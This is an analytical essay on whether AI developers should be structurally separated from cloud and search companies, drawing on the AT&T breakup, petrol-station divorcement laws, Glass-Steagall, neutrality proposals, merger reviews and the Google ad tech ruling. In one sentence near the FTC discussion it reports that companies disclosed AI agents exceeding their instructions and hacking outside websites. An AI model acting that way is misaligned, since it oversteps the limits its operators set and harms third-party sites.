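Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, counted American inventors' patents before and after the breakup. They treated a technology as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared it with other technologies in the same narrow class. The table gives their estimates from 1982, when AT&T agreed to the breakup and inventors may have begun to prepare for it, to 1990.

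| What they measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All patents in affected technologies | +19% |
| The same, leaving out Bell's own patents | +21% |
| Patents filed by Bell's successor companies | −24% |
| Highly cited patents filed by Bell's successor companies | +37% |
| Number of different technical approaches with new patents | +7% |

The increase in the first row amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents. The estimated increase has a wide margin of error, from 7% to 31%. Some of it could have come from a change in patent law or from the growth of software, but the increase is still 16% without software and data patents. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so they weren't just patenting more of their existing work.

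Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have filed without the breakup. They based the comparison on a weighted average of patent filings by IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), which had closely matched Bell's filings before 1982. But the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's decline.

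Bell's successors filed fewer patents overall but more of the patents that other inventors cited most. One explanation is that a monopolist has little reason to invent something that would replace its own profitable products. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record them.

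Companies with earlier patents accounted for 63% of the additional patenting, and most of them had already worked in the same narrow field. They had the skills before the breakup but had not been able to sell to Bell's local companies. Some of the gains went abroad. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit ten years later. A similar shift in AI would concern people who want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

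We can't learn much from the AT&T breakup about separating AI research from commercial use, because AT&T kept both Bell Labs and the long-distance and equipment businesses that used the lab's inventions. Bell Labs lost its link to the local networks but still belonged to a company that sold products, which may be one reason its best work survived.

Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis for Standard Oil, which had used its control of pipelines and its contracts with railways to exclude competing oil companies. After a court order split it into 34 companies in 1911, oil-related patents rose by an estimated 15%. This evidence is much weaker. Early patent records rarely name the owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related fields from patents of the 1930s. That method could easily select fields in which oil research grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

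How far the AT&T result applies to AI depends on whether any company controls something like a local telephone network. A manufacturer that could not sell to Bell lost access to more than 80% of the American market. A developer that Amazon turns away can ask Microsoft, Google or a smaller cloud company, although it may have to wait if chips are scarce. Breaking up the cloud companies is therefore less promising than breaking up AT&T was.

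Google's search records are a closer match, because no competitor can collect as many. But putting Gemini and the search engine under different owners would leave the records with the search engine, so competitors would still need access to them.

Watzinger and Schnitzer leave open whether AT&T's breakup can serve as a model for today's technology companies. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), they warn that breakups can be enormously costly and make sense only if no less costly remedy would bring the same benefits.

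### Oil refiners and petrol stations

The evidence on petrol stations is less encouraging. Several American states passed "divorcement" laws that restrict oil refiners' operation of petrol stations or, in the strictest cases, ban it. Supporters feared that refiner-run stations would drive out independent dealers selling the same brand.

*Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control* (Vita, 1999) compared monthly petrol prices from 1995 to 1997 across US states with and without laws restricting refiners from running petrol stations. After adjusting for crude oil prices, transport costs, fuel standards, income and other differences, it found that prices were about 2.7 cents a gallon higher in states with these laws, with a likely range of 1.3 to 4 cents. The increase was about 5% of the average pre-tax price in the data. The higher prices cost drivers in those states roughly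 $112 million a year, and Vita estimated that a national law would cost about $2.5 billion.

No state adopted or repealed a law during those three years, so Vita could only compare one state with another. If states with expensive petrol were more likely to pass these laws, the laws may not have caused the high prices. He summarises an earlier study of Maryland that avoids this problem by comparing prices before and after the law. At stations that refiners had to give up, full-service prices rose by 6.7 cents and self-service prices by 1.4 cents relative to competitors' prices. Many of these stations also shortened their opening hours.

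The likely cause is the double margin described earlier, since a refiner and an independent dealer each add their own profit to the price.

The oil industry has opposed divorcement laws, and some of the published criticism of them comes from people close to the industry. *Divorced from the facts* (Goldstein, Gold and Kleit, 1998) had three authors, two of whom worked for Pirinc, an oil-industry research body. Vita was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, which has also argued against these laws, though he published his paper as his own view.

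The commission's economists later found a more balanced result. From the mid-2000s, refiners sold almost all their American stations without any law requiring it. Hosken and Taylor (2020), in *Vertical Disintegration*, followed daily prices in Florida and New Jersey from 2002 to 2015, a period in which three refiners sold 675 stations there. They looked for two opposite effects:

- Prices at the stations that refiners had sold rose by 1.2 cents a gallon on average, compared with stations that had never belonged to a refiner and did not compete with one that did. The increase was about 0.8 cents in Florida and 2.5 cents in New Jersey.
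- Prices at unbranded stations, which sell petrol under their own name, fell by 1.4 to 1.8 cents compared with stations that sold a refiner's brand. This is what one would expect if refiners had been overcharging independent competitors while they still owned stations themselves.

A stricter comparison confirmed the second effect in Florida but not in New Jersey. Overall, the average price fell by at most 0.45 cents in Florida and rose by at most 0.08 cents in New Jersey. Both changes are tiny next to a pump price of about $3.

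Refiners chose when to leave the retail business, probably once owning stations no longer saved them much. A law would also force sales where joint ownership still saved a lot, so the cost could be higher than Hosken and Taylor's figures suggest.

The petrol studies are most relevant to AI companies that own a whole supply chain. If Google were separated, it would lose the savings from supplying Gemini with its own compute at cost. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic produces much smaller savings, so forcing Amazon to sell it should have little direct effect on what customers pay.

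Petrol is also a much simpler product and changes little from year to year, so these studies could not have detected the kind of benefit that Watzinger and Schnitzer found in telephones, where new companies brought new inventions.

### Banks that also sold securities

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which Jayapal's plan resembles, barred commercial banks from underwriting securities. To underwrite a bond, a bank buys it from the company issuing it and resells it to investors. Lawmakers feared that banks would abuse this position. For example, a bank that had lent $10 million to a company close to failure could help the company sell bonds to the public, have it repay the loan with the proceeds, and leave the buyers with the loss.

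Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared the performance of securities that commercial banks and specialised investment banks had underwritten before the Act. They found no evidence that commercial banks had fooled the public into buying worse securities. Investors seem to have known about the conflict of interest and taken it into account.

Banks also had a reason to reassure investors. In a second study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), Kroszner and Rajan found that banks got higher prices for the securities they sold if they kept underwriting separate from lending. Kroszner and Rajan thought rules requiring such internal barriers might be reasonable, but that the market might push banks to build them anyway.

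Evidence from the Act's last years points the other way. By then, regulators had relaxed the separation and let commercial banks underwrite securities through subsidiaries. In a European Central Bank working paper, Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo examined about 4,000 corporate debt securities from this period and found that those underwritten by the banks' subsidiaries were more likely to default than those underwritten by investment banks.

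These findings don't necessarily conflict, since investors may have been more alert in the 1920s or the banks more eager for new business in the 1990s. But the banks in the later study had already put underwriting into separate subsidiaries, so a separate subsidiary doesn't guarantee quality. A higher default rate doesn't prove deception, because buyers may have known the securities were riskier and paid less for them.

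The separation also weakened long before Congress repealed the ban on common ownership in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* attributes this gradual weakening to market changes, new laws and generous interpretations by regulators and courts. Some people blame the repeal for the financial crisis that began less than a decade later. A separation rule for AI would probably come under pressure sooner, because AI products change faster than bank loans.

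Investors before 1933 could protect themselves by paying less for a security or not buying it. An AI developer has fewer options. Anthropic knows about Amazon's conflict of interest, but it can't easily replace a supplier of that size and may not notice slightly worse service. Market pressure is therefore less likely to restrain a cloud company than it was to restrain a bank.

Regulators chose a milder form of separation for stock research. In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had recommended companies' shares to win those companies' banking business. The banks kept both research and investment banking, but they had to give research its own budget and stop basing analysts' pay on investment-banking revenue. Bankers could also no longer help decide which companies the analysts covered.

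An AI developer could adopt similar rules for the researchers who decide whether a model is safe to release. These rules would be harder to enforce than the ones for analysts. Analysts' recommendations are public, so anyone can later compare them with the share price. When a laboratory releases a model too early, outsiders may never learn what its researchers advised.

### Is joint ownership usually good for customers?

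These cases are a small sample, and an unusual one because governments mostly intervene where they already suspect a problem. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) takes a much broader view, reviewing about 25 years of research on which activities companies do best to keep in-house and how joint ownership affects prices, output, investment and profits.

They concluded that joint ownership of several stages of production is usually efficient and usually benefits customers, so authorities should have to show that a particular arrangement is harmful before acting against it. They were especially critical of laws that stop manufacturers or refiners from owning shops and petrol stations, because they found that these laws generally made customers worse off.

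This is a strong argument against a ban that covers every company in an industry, including small ones, but a weaker one against a rule for a single company that controls something its competitors need. Most of the companies in the review had chosen to combine their businesses, presumably to save money, and few had Bell's power over an entire market, so we can learn little from their average about companies like Bell. Lafontaine and Slade's test also allows intervention, since the government could have met it in the AT&T case.

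Price studies can also miss slower effects. A merger that cuts prices by 1% this year looks good in such a study even if it discourages a competitor from developing a better product five years later. This is especially important in AI, where a new model can make last year's leader obsolete. But it isn't enough reason to dismiss every unfavourable price study, because supporters of separation would still have to show that a rule for AI would lead to more innovation, and nobody has shown that yet.

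Studies of particular industries, which Hosken and Taylor summarise, give a more mixed picture than the review:

- After Pepsi and Coca-Cola bought some of their bottlers, their own drinks became about 1% cheaper. Competing drinks from the same bottlers became about 1% dearer.
- After the cable company Time Warner merged with the broadcaster Turner in 1996, basic cable became cheaper, but Time Warner dropped or excluded some competing channels.
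- After an oil refiner bought a chain of stations in California, it charged independent stations more for petrol. A later study confirmed this but found no increase in the average price that drivers paid.
- After a 1948 antitrust case forced American film studios to sell their cinemas, ticket prices rose.
- In cement and concrete, joint ownership did not appear to harm competitors.

So joint ownership can lower a company's own prices and also hurt its competitors, as the worked examples for cloud companies suggested. Lafontaine and Slade are probably right about the typical case, but the soft drink and cable studies show that joint ownership does harm competitors in some industries. The breakup of the film studios is the only forced separation on this list, and customers paid more afterwards.

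### Which conditions hold in frontier AI?

The table lists the conditions that seem to have made the most difference. The last column is a judgement about AI at the end of 2026, and the answers could change quickly if chips became plentiful or one cloud company gained a large lead over the others.

| Condition | What happened elsewhere | Does it hold in frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors depend on one company's service | Separation helped when Bell controlled most local telephone lines | Partly. Several cloud companies compete, but developers have few alternatives when chips are scarce. Google's search records have no close substitute |
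| The owner is already shutting competitors out | Separation ended Bell's power to keep other manufacturers' equipment off its network | Not shown for compute. A court found illegal exclusive contracts in Google's search business, but not in AI |
| Skilled competitors are ready to expand | Experienced companies produced 63% of the extra patents after the Bell breakup | Yes, but some of them rely on cloud companies for money |
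| Competitors can reach customers | Bell's free patents did the most good in industries where Bell did not control the customers | Partly. ChatGPT built a huge audience by itself, but Google still has a strong position on phones |
| One owner saves customers a second profit margin | Prices rose at petrol stations that refiners gave up | Yes for Google, which owns the whole chain. Hardly at all for a 15% shareholding |
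| Research keeps its source of money | Bell Labs stayed with a company that sold products, and its best work continued | Not if a laboratory has to give up its products. A ban on cloud investors would mainly hurt new developers |
| Customers can see a conflict of interest and respond to it | Investors seem to have protected themselves before Glass-Steagall | Partly. Large shareholdings are public, but slightly worse service is hard to detect |
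| The law covers shares and shared management | Railways kept their coal mines because the Hepburn Act's test was too narrow | Depends on the text. Ramzanali's bill covers both, but a ban on "controlling interests" would miss most current stakes |

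## Could milder rules or existing law do the same work?

Separation removes a company's reason to treat its competitors badly. A neutrality rule bans the bad treatment but leaves the reason in place, so it works only if someone notices violations. Governments can also review investments, restrict who sits on boards and make it easier for customers to leave. Some authorities could order a separation under existing laws.

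### What the neutrality proposal would require

The sample legislative text in Ramzanali and Rajan's January 2026 proposal covers practically anyone who offers a foundation model over the internet in the United States, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It sets no minimum size, and its definition of a model is as loose as the one in Ramzanali's cloud bill.

A provider could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. The duty would cover prices, discounts, speed, reliability, request limits and access to new versions. It would apply equally when the provider owns or has invested in one of the customers. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI would have to serve Harvey's competitors on the same terms as Harvey. Providers could still charge more for a faster service, as long as anyone could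 buy it.

The text also bans five specific practices:

- bundling access to a model with a product that the model doesn't need
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power or another resource is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using an application company's confidential information to compete with it
- making access to the provider's other products depend on any of these practices

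The ban on bundling looks too broad. Read literally, it might stop Microsoft from selling Office with its Copilot assistant included, which many customers presumably want.

Providers would have to publish all their prices and their policies on service quality and refusing customers. Publication would expose secret discounts for favoured companies. But it would also let the three developers that receive 88% of business spending on model APIs see each other's price cuts immediately, which could make them less willing to cut prices.

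### Which refusals would the law allow?

A provider could refuse customers that a foreign adversary controls, or that appear on government sanctions and security lists. It could also do whatever the law or a court required. Another exception is meant to cover fraud, malicious use and security incidents, but the sample text contains a drafting mistake. It states that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against such activity, when the aim is surely to make clear that the law doesn't prevent this.

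Competition with the customer is not on the list. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf. That seems likely, but the law bans only unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and Anthropic could have argued that a start-up about to join OpenAI was in a different position from an independent one.

The exceptions also don't mention gradual releases. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of organisations, a customer it left out could have complained about unequal "version availability", which the text lists. A drafter should add an exception for limited releases that follow published safety criteria. Otherwise a fair competition rule could push developers to release dangerous models to everyone at once.

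Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law. They mention the FTC, the FCC and a possible new digital regulator, and suggest that states and private parties could also sue. They want Congress to act because they consider the alternatives weaker. The FTC could try to write a neutrality rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition, but they expect companies to challenge it in court. Lawsuits could impose neutrality on only one developer at a time, and voluntary promises tend to fail when nobody checks them.

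### When a competitor's jobs go to the back of the queue

Suppose a cloud company owns part of developer A and rents chips to A's competitor, developer B. When chips run short, the cloud company gives B's jobs lower priority.

The sample text might not forbid this. Its main duty protects customers of models, and B is renting chips. The ban on favouring affiliates covers computing "used to make available a foundation model". If B uses the chips to answer its users' requests, the ban probably applies, since the large cloud companies also offer models and so count as providers. If B is training a new model, the ban may not apply, because B isn't yet making anything available. Congress would need to extend neutrality to the cloud itself, as Ramzanali's separate cloud bill does.

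B would still have to discover what had happened, and it sees only its own waiting times. Say that jobs wait an hour on average, that individual waits typically differ from the average by another hour, and that B's jobs wait 10% longer than A's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator would need records of this many jobs from each developer:

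n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

With a spread of 60 minutes and a difference of 6 minutes, that comes to about 1,570 jobs each. If B's jobs waited 50% longer, 63 jobs each would be enough. A developer that starts only a few large training runs a year might never have enough runs to prove a small delay.

Even a clear difference in treatment might have an innocent explanation, such as A having reserved capacity years ahead while B wanted it at short notice. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FTC's staff report as evidence that a cloud company has already given its partner priority over a start-up. But even with internal documents, the staff didn't establish that the cloud company did this because it held shares in the partner.

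Selling the shares would remove part of this dispute, because the cloud company would no longer profit as a shareholder when A beat B. But A would still be the bigger customer, and B might wait just as long for chips. If lawmakers mainly want to help small developers get chips, reserving some capacity for them would work better.

Separation itself comes in a mild and a drastic form, and they differ from neutrality in different ways:

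| | Neutrality rule | Sale of a minority stake | Split of a cloud company from its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breaches | Easy for a public cut-off or price rise, hard for a slower queue | Mostly easy, though contracts can replace shares | Fairly easy once the law defines a model |
| Cost of supervision | Continuous, with access to technical records | Low after the sale | High during the split, then lower |
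| Lost savings from integration | Small, since the company can keep working as one | Small, since the companies were already separate | Possibly large, especially for Google |
| Reversal | Repeal the rule | Buy shares again, at the new price | Very difficult after staff and systems have moved |

Supervisors also have to do more than compare prices, because a developer can charge every application company the same price for its model and still drive competitors out of business. Suppose a developer spends $4 to supply one unit of model use and charges every application company $10, including, on paper, its own application division. Each application company spends another $2 per unit on its own work. The developer then sells its own application for $11 per unit. A competitor that matches this price loses $1 per unit. The developer's application division also loses $1 on paper, but the developer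 as a whole earns $5.

To prevent this, the regulator would have to check whether the application division could survive on its own at the prices it charges. That requires separate accounts, so an effective neutrality rule may closely resemble functional separation.

Easy reversal can also be a weakness. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. A start-up could hardly plan around a protection that changed with each administration. California kept its own net neutrality law, and Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states might be able to pass similar laws for AI.

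A neutrality rule seems the better place to start for open refusals like the Windsurf case, because it requires no breakup and both the customer and the public can see the refusal. The argument for starting there is much weaker for the chip queue, at least until regulators can inspect it.

### What happened when authorities reviewed the partnerships

Merger review lets an authority stop a harmful deal before the companies combine. It worked badly for AI partnerships because the cloud companies gained influence and large contracts without buying the developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which is less than control. EU merger law generally requires lasting control.

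| Partnership | Outcome in the UK | Outcome in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review | 2024: Microsoft had not gained lasting control, so merger law did not apply |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: the deal did not meet the thresholds for UK turnover or market share | No formal merger review appears to have followed |
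| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: Google had not gained material influence | No formal merger review appears to have followed |

In each of these decisions, the authorities concluded that they had no merger to review, so they did not assess whether the partnership would harm competition. The British review of Microsoft took about fifteen months to reach that conclusion.

In January 2025, after the Amazon decision, the CMA gained the power to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and over £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some link to the UK. A small developer's low sales would no longer end the review. The CMA would still have to show material influence, which is difficult when the shares carry no votes.

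American law has a similar gap. Companies must give regulators advance notice of many large purchases of voting shares, but generally not of non-voting shares or loans they have not yet converted into voting shares. Amazon's investment in Anthropic consists largely of these exempt forms. In the search case, the Justice Department proposed requiring Google to report its AI investments, which would have covered such deals, but the judge rejected the proposal. Congress could require advance notice of any large investment by a compute supplier in a developer, whatever its form. This would not block any deals, but regulators would know about each one beforehand.

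Limits on board seats solve a smaller problem than structural separation does. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the partnership. An investor without a seat can't listen to board discussions, but it can still learn a great deal from its contracts with the developer and from the developer's use of its cloud.

The EU has also made it easier to switch cloud providers. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. This should help an ordinary business that stores files with Amazon, but it does much less for Anthropic, which has a long spending commitment to Amazon and software written for Amazon's chips. Anthropic would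 still have to rewrite that software to switch, and the Act still allows penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

### Who could order a separation today?

In the United States, Congress could require separation, and a court can order it after finding that a company has broken antitrust law. The FTC can bring cases before a court or its own administrative judge. The Clayton Act, the main merger law, also covers purchases of minority stakes, and the government can challenge those purchases long afterwards.

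The US government successfully challenged du Pont, a chemical company that supplied paint and fabrics to General Motors, for owning 23% of General Motors' shares. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the shareholding was illegal because it helped du Pont win General Motors' orders, even though du Pont had bought the shares about forty years earlier. In 1961 the Court required du Pont to sell all of them.

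Amazon also supplies a company it partly owns, so the du Pont case shows that American law can already reach such a stake. But du Pont's shares carried votes, unlike Amazon's. The Court also worried that other paint and fabric suppliers would lose a huge customer, whereas Anthropic buys compute from Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon. To protect competing AI developers, the government would need a different argument, and would have to prove that Amazon's stake was likely to reduce competition among models.

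There is no sign that the FTC is preparing such a case. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. The investigation could lead to restrictions on how companies run their agents, but it isn't about who owns the companies.

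American antitrust agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, although trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Two of the attempts were against Google, and the third was the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) describes that loss as a disappointment for supporters of tougher enforcement.

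The European Commission can order a company to sell a business after finding that it broke EU antitrust law, but only if no conduct rule would be as effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more than a sale. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can also impose structural remedies or temporarily ban acquisitions if a designated platform breaks the Act's rules three times in eight years. In November 2025 the Commission began to examine whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Act. Designation would first impose duties of fair conduct on them, so a separation by this route would take many years.

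British law comes closest to what supporters of separation want. After a market investigation, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can force a company to sell a business because the structure of the market harms competition, even if nobody has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell three airports. Since October 2025, Google's search business has been under a newer British regime for the most powerful digital companies. This regime lets the CMA set conduct rules and, after a further investigation, order stronger remedies.

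The CMA showed it will act against American companies by making Meta sell the image library Giphy. Forcing Google or Amazon to give up a central part of its business would be a far bigger step, and the American government would probably object strongly.

### Why a judge let Google keep its advertising business

Judge Leonie Brinkema's ruling on Google's advertising business is the best recent evidence of how an American court treats a request for separation. Publishers use Google's DFP tool to manage the advertising space on their websites and its AdX exchange to auction that space. In April 2025 Judge Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised these markets and tied the two products together. A feature called Last Look had let Google see competitors' bids and then outbid them (Deutscher, 2026, *In landmark ruling, court declines to break up Google’s advertising business*).

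The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both products. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order the sale, and the court unsealed her full opinion two weeks later. She called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account of the opinion, describes several reasons Judge Brinkema did not order a breakup. She thought it would be too complex and that rules on conduct could achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that courts don't order sales in cases about illegal tying. She also faulted the government for having no committed buyer, although interested companies had testified that they needed to examine AdX before making an offer.

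Judge Brinkema also gave AI as a reason. She acknowledged that it had changed advertising technology less than search, but she expected "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" that could overtake a long breakup.

Google must instead make AdX and DFP work with competing products, including those of Prebid, an open-source bidding system. It may not steer bids from its AdWords buying tool to its own exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. It must also share more auction data and accept a monitor. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government had requested.

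The Department of Justice (2026) called the result a significant victory. It pointed out that the court accepted ending a monopoly as a proper aim, and that remedies may cover products outside the monopolised market. A court could therefore restrict an AI product in a case about another market, as Judge Mehta did with Gemini in the search case. The department may still appeal against the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

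Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges have now found Google guilty and let it keep its "competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. Montoya objects more specifically that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another. For example, it dropped First Look and Last Look but then introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which the court also found harmful. Judge Brinkema gave this history little weight and rejected almost all of the proposed protections against retaliation.

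In AI too, a start-up that depends on Claude or on Amazon's chips may not dare to complain about its supplier for fear of retaliation. Ramzanali and Rajan's sample text doesn't ban retaliation, but it should, because a neutrality rule relies heavily on complaints.

After the ruling, an American court seems unlikely to separate Gemini from Google's search engine. Google had merged AdX and DFP years before the ruling, and it argued that nobody could separate them. It could make the same argument about Gemini, which already writes the summaries in its search results. A company that fears a breakup therefore has good reason to integrate its products as tightly as possible while the case is under way.

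Most of these obstacles wouldn't apply to Amazon's shares in Anthropic. The companies are already separate, the shares trade publicly, and there would be plenty of buyers. But the government would first have to prove that the shareholding was illegal, and this ruling doesn't make that any easier or harder.

Delay is a problem in both kinds of case. The government sued over advertising in January 2023 and got its remedy more than three and a half years later, not counting any appeal. Over roughly the same period, the share of Anthropic's revenue coming through cloud marketplaces quadrupled. If a judge can reject a breakup because AI may change the market first, then delay weakens the remedy, and this would happen most in AI cases.

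The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for the same conduct in September 2025 but, unlike the US court, took the preliminary view that only selling part of Google's services would end the conflicts of interest, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). The court and the Commission largely agreed about what Google had done, so they disagree mostly about how far to trust a company to follow rules that cost it money.

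### Should governments wait for proof of harm?

Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that slow enforcement after the event can't keep up with technology markets. Baer once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Wheeler chaired the FCC. A year earlier, in *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) called on Congress to set the rules for AI and competition quickly, arguing that existing antitrust policy was designed for a "relatively static industrial age".

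The advertising case supports their argument about speed. Publishers paid too much for years, and no order made in 2026 can bring back the competitors that might have grown in the meantime. During a similar delay in AI, a developer may adapt its software to one supplier's chips and sign contracts that last until 2036.

The best reply is that people are bad at predicting what a new market will need. Witnesses at Google's 2023 search trial didn't foresee how soon chatbots would compete with search, and a ban on cloud investors that year would have blocked money that helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI. Howell (2026) argues more generally in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation* that rules set in advance can increase competition a little now but reduce innovation later.

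*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) makes a fuller case against early intervention. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares competition authorities to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't committed yet. He sees the partnerships as a sensible division of labour in which cloud companies provide money and computers, and developers provide expertise. Most developers deal with several cloud companies, which makes it hard for any one of them to shut out competitors. The investments also make it cheaper for new developers to enter the market.

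Much of this argument is convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither now depends on a single cloud provider. It is less convincing for a start-up that can't get chips from anyone during a shortage.

Barnett also argues that leading digital companies often lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. One of the examples, Facebook, supports the opposite conclusion. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, while TikTok reached 67%. But the same survey found that Instagram, which Facebook's owner had bought in 2012, rose from 52% to 62%. The company kept many teenagers partly because it had bought a young competitor early, which is the kind of deal that early intervention is supposed to catch.

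Ramzanali and Rajan also reply that even if the leading model changes every few months, each leader may exploit its customers while it is ahead, which they call a "serial monopoly". Application companies would always face a powerful supplier, though not always the same one. They also warn that a short lead could become permanent if models become better than people at improving models. The serial monopoly argument depends on how easily customers can switch, and many already use several models. The risk of a permanent lead would be a much stronger reason to act early, since a court could do little about it later.

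Both sides are weighing two possible mistakes. Suppose p is the chance that serious harm will occur without a rule. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary rule

where the harm avoided is what remains after subtracting the cost of the rule. If p is 20%, the harm avoided has to be more than four times the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Nobody knows these numbers for AI partnerships, but the formula does show why the same person could reasonably support an early neutrality rule and oppose an early breakup. The neutrality rule costs less if it proves unnecessary, and Congress can repeal it.

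Some measures are cheap enough to make sense even if Barnett is probably right. Cloud companies could have to record which customers waited for chips and why, and to report their investments in developers. They would spend a little on storage and paperwork, and if a developer later claimed that its supplier had pushed it to the back of the queue, a court could check the records.

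## How should the rules vary with the size of a firm and the risk of its models?

Vipra and Korinek sketched all three separation rules in 2023 as a last resort. They thought the right form would depend on company size, the severity of the risks and the business models involved, but they gave no thresholds. Later AI proposals and laws do set thresholds, but these are based on very different measures.

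### Deciding which companies to cover

**Company value.** Jayapal's framework would require companies worth more than $1 billion to get approval from Congress, and smaller ones to get it from the new federal authority. A company's value mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future, so a start-up could cross the threshold before it had a working product. Outsiders learn a private company's value only when it sells shares. A company that wanted to avoid a vote in Congress could instead borrow money, or take convertible loans that set no share price until later. The threshold is also low for frontier AI, since investors valued OpenAI at more than 800 times that amount. A start-up worth $1.1 billion would need the same approval as OpenAI but would have far fewer lobbyists to help secure it.

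California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, put their main safety duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than a company's value. California also counts the revenue of companies under the same control, so Google couldn't escape the duties by moving Gemini into a small subsidiary. But California's threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, so a developer that grew from $60 million in 2027 to $600 million in 2028 would face the full duties only in 2029. A laboratory with a rich backer could stay below the threshold indefinitely by using its models internally and selling nothing.

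**Research spending.** In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They proposed this threshold for safety rules, not limits on ownership. Including planned spending avoids the delay in the revenue test. They also expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models, so lawmakers would have to update the threshold less often than one based on models. A developer might still stay under the threshold by letting a partner pay for some of its compute. If it spent $600 million in cash and used $500 million in free cloud credits, a regulator that counted only cash would not cover it. The law should count credits at the normal price of the compute.

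**Market share** comes closest to the usual reason for separation, because it gives some idea of whether customers can go elsewhere. But a company can always argue that its market should be defined more widely. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs but only about 3% of the American chatbot market. Shares can also change faster than a regulator can act. The 2024 update of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that GPT-4 had a significant lead in September 2023. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

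Jayapal's framework includes such a trigger alongside the charter. Companies that used market dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face separation orders, according to Broadband Breakfast. The regulator would have to prove both the dominance and the misuse, which could take years.

**Training compute.** A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

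where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line of 10²⁵ in the Sanders bill. Now suppose that the developer spent another 2 × 10²⁴ operations on having an older model write some of the training text. Whether the new model crosses the line depends on whether that work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions like this, including whether to count failed training runs and what to do about models that keep learning after release.

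Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models of this type also do better when they run longer on each answer, which uses compute after training.

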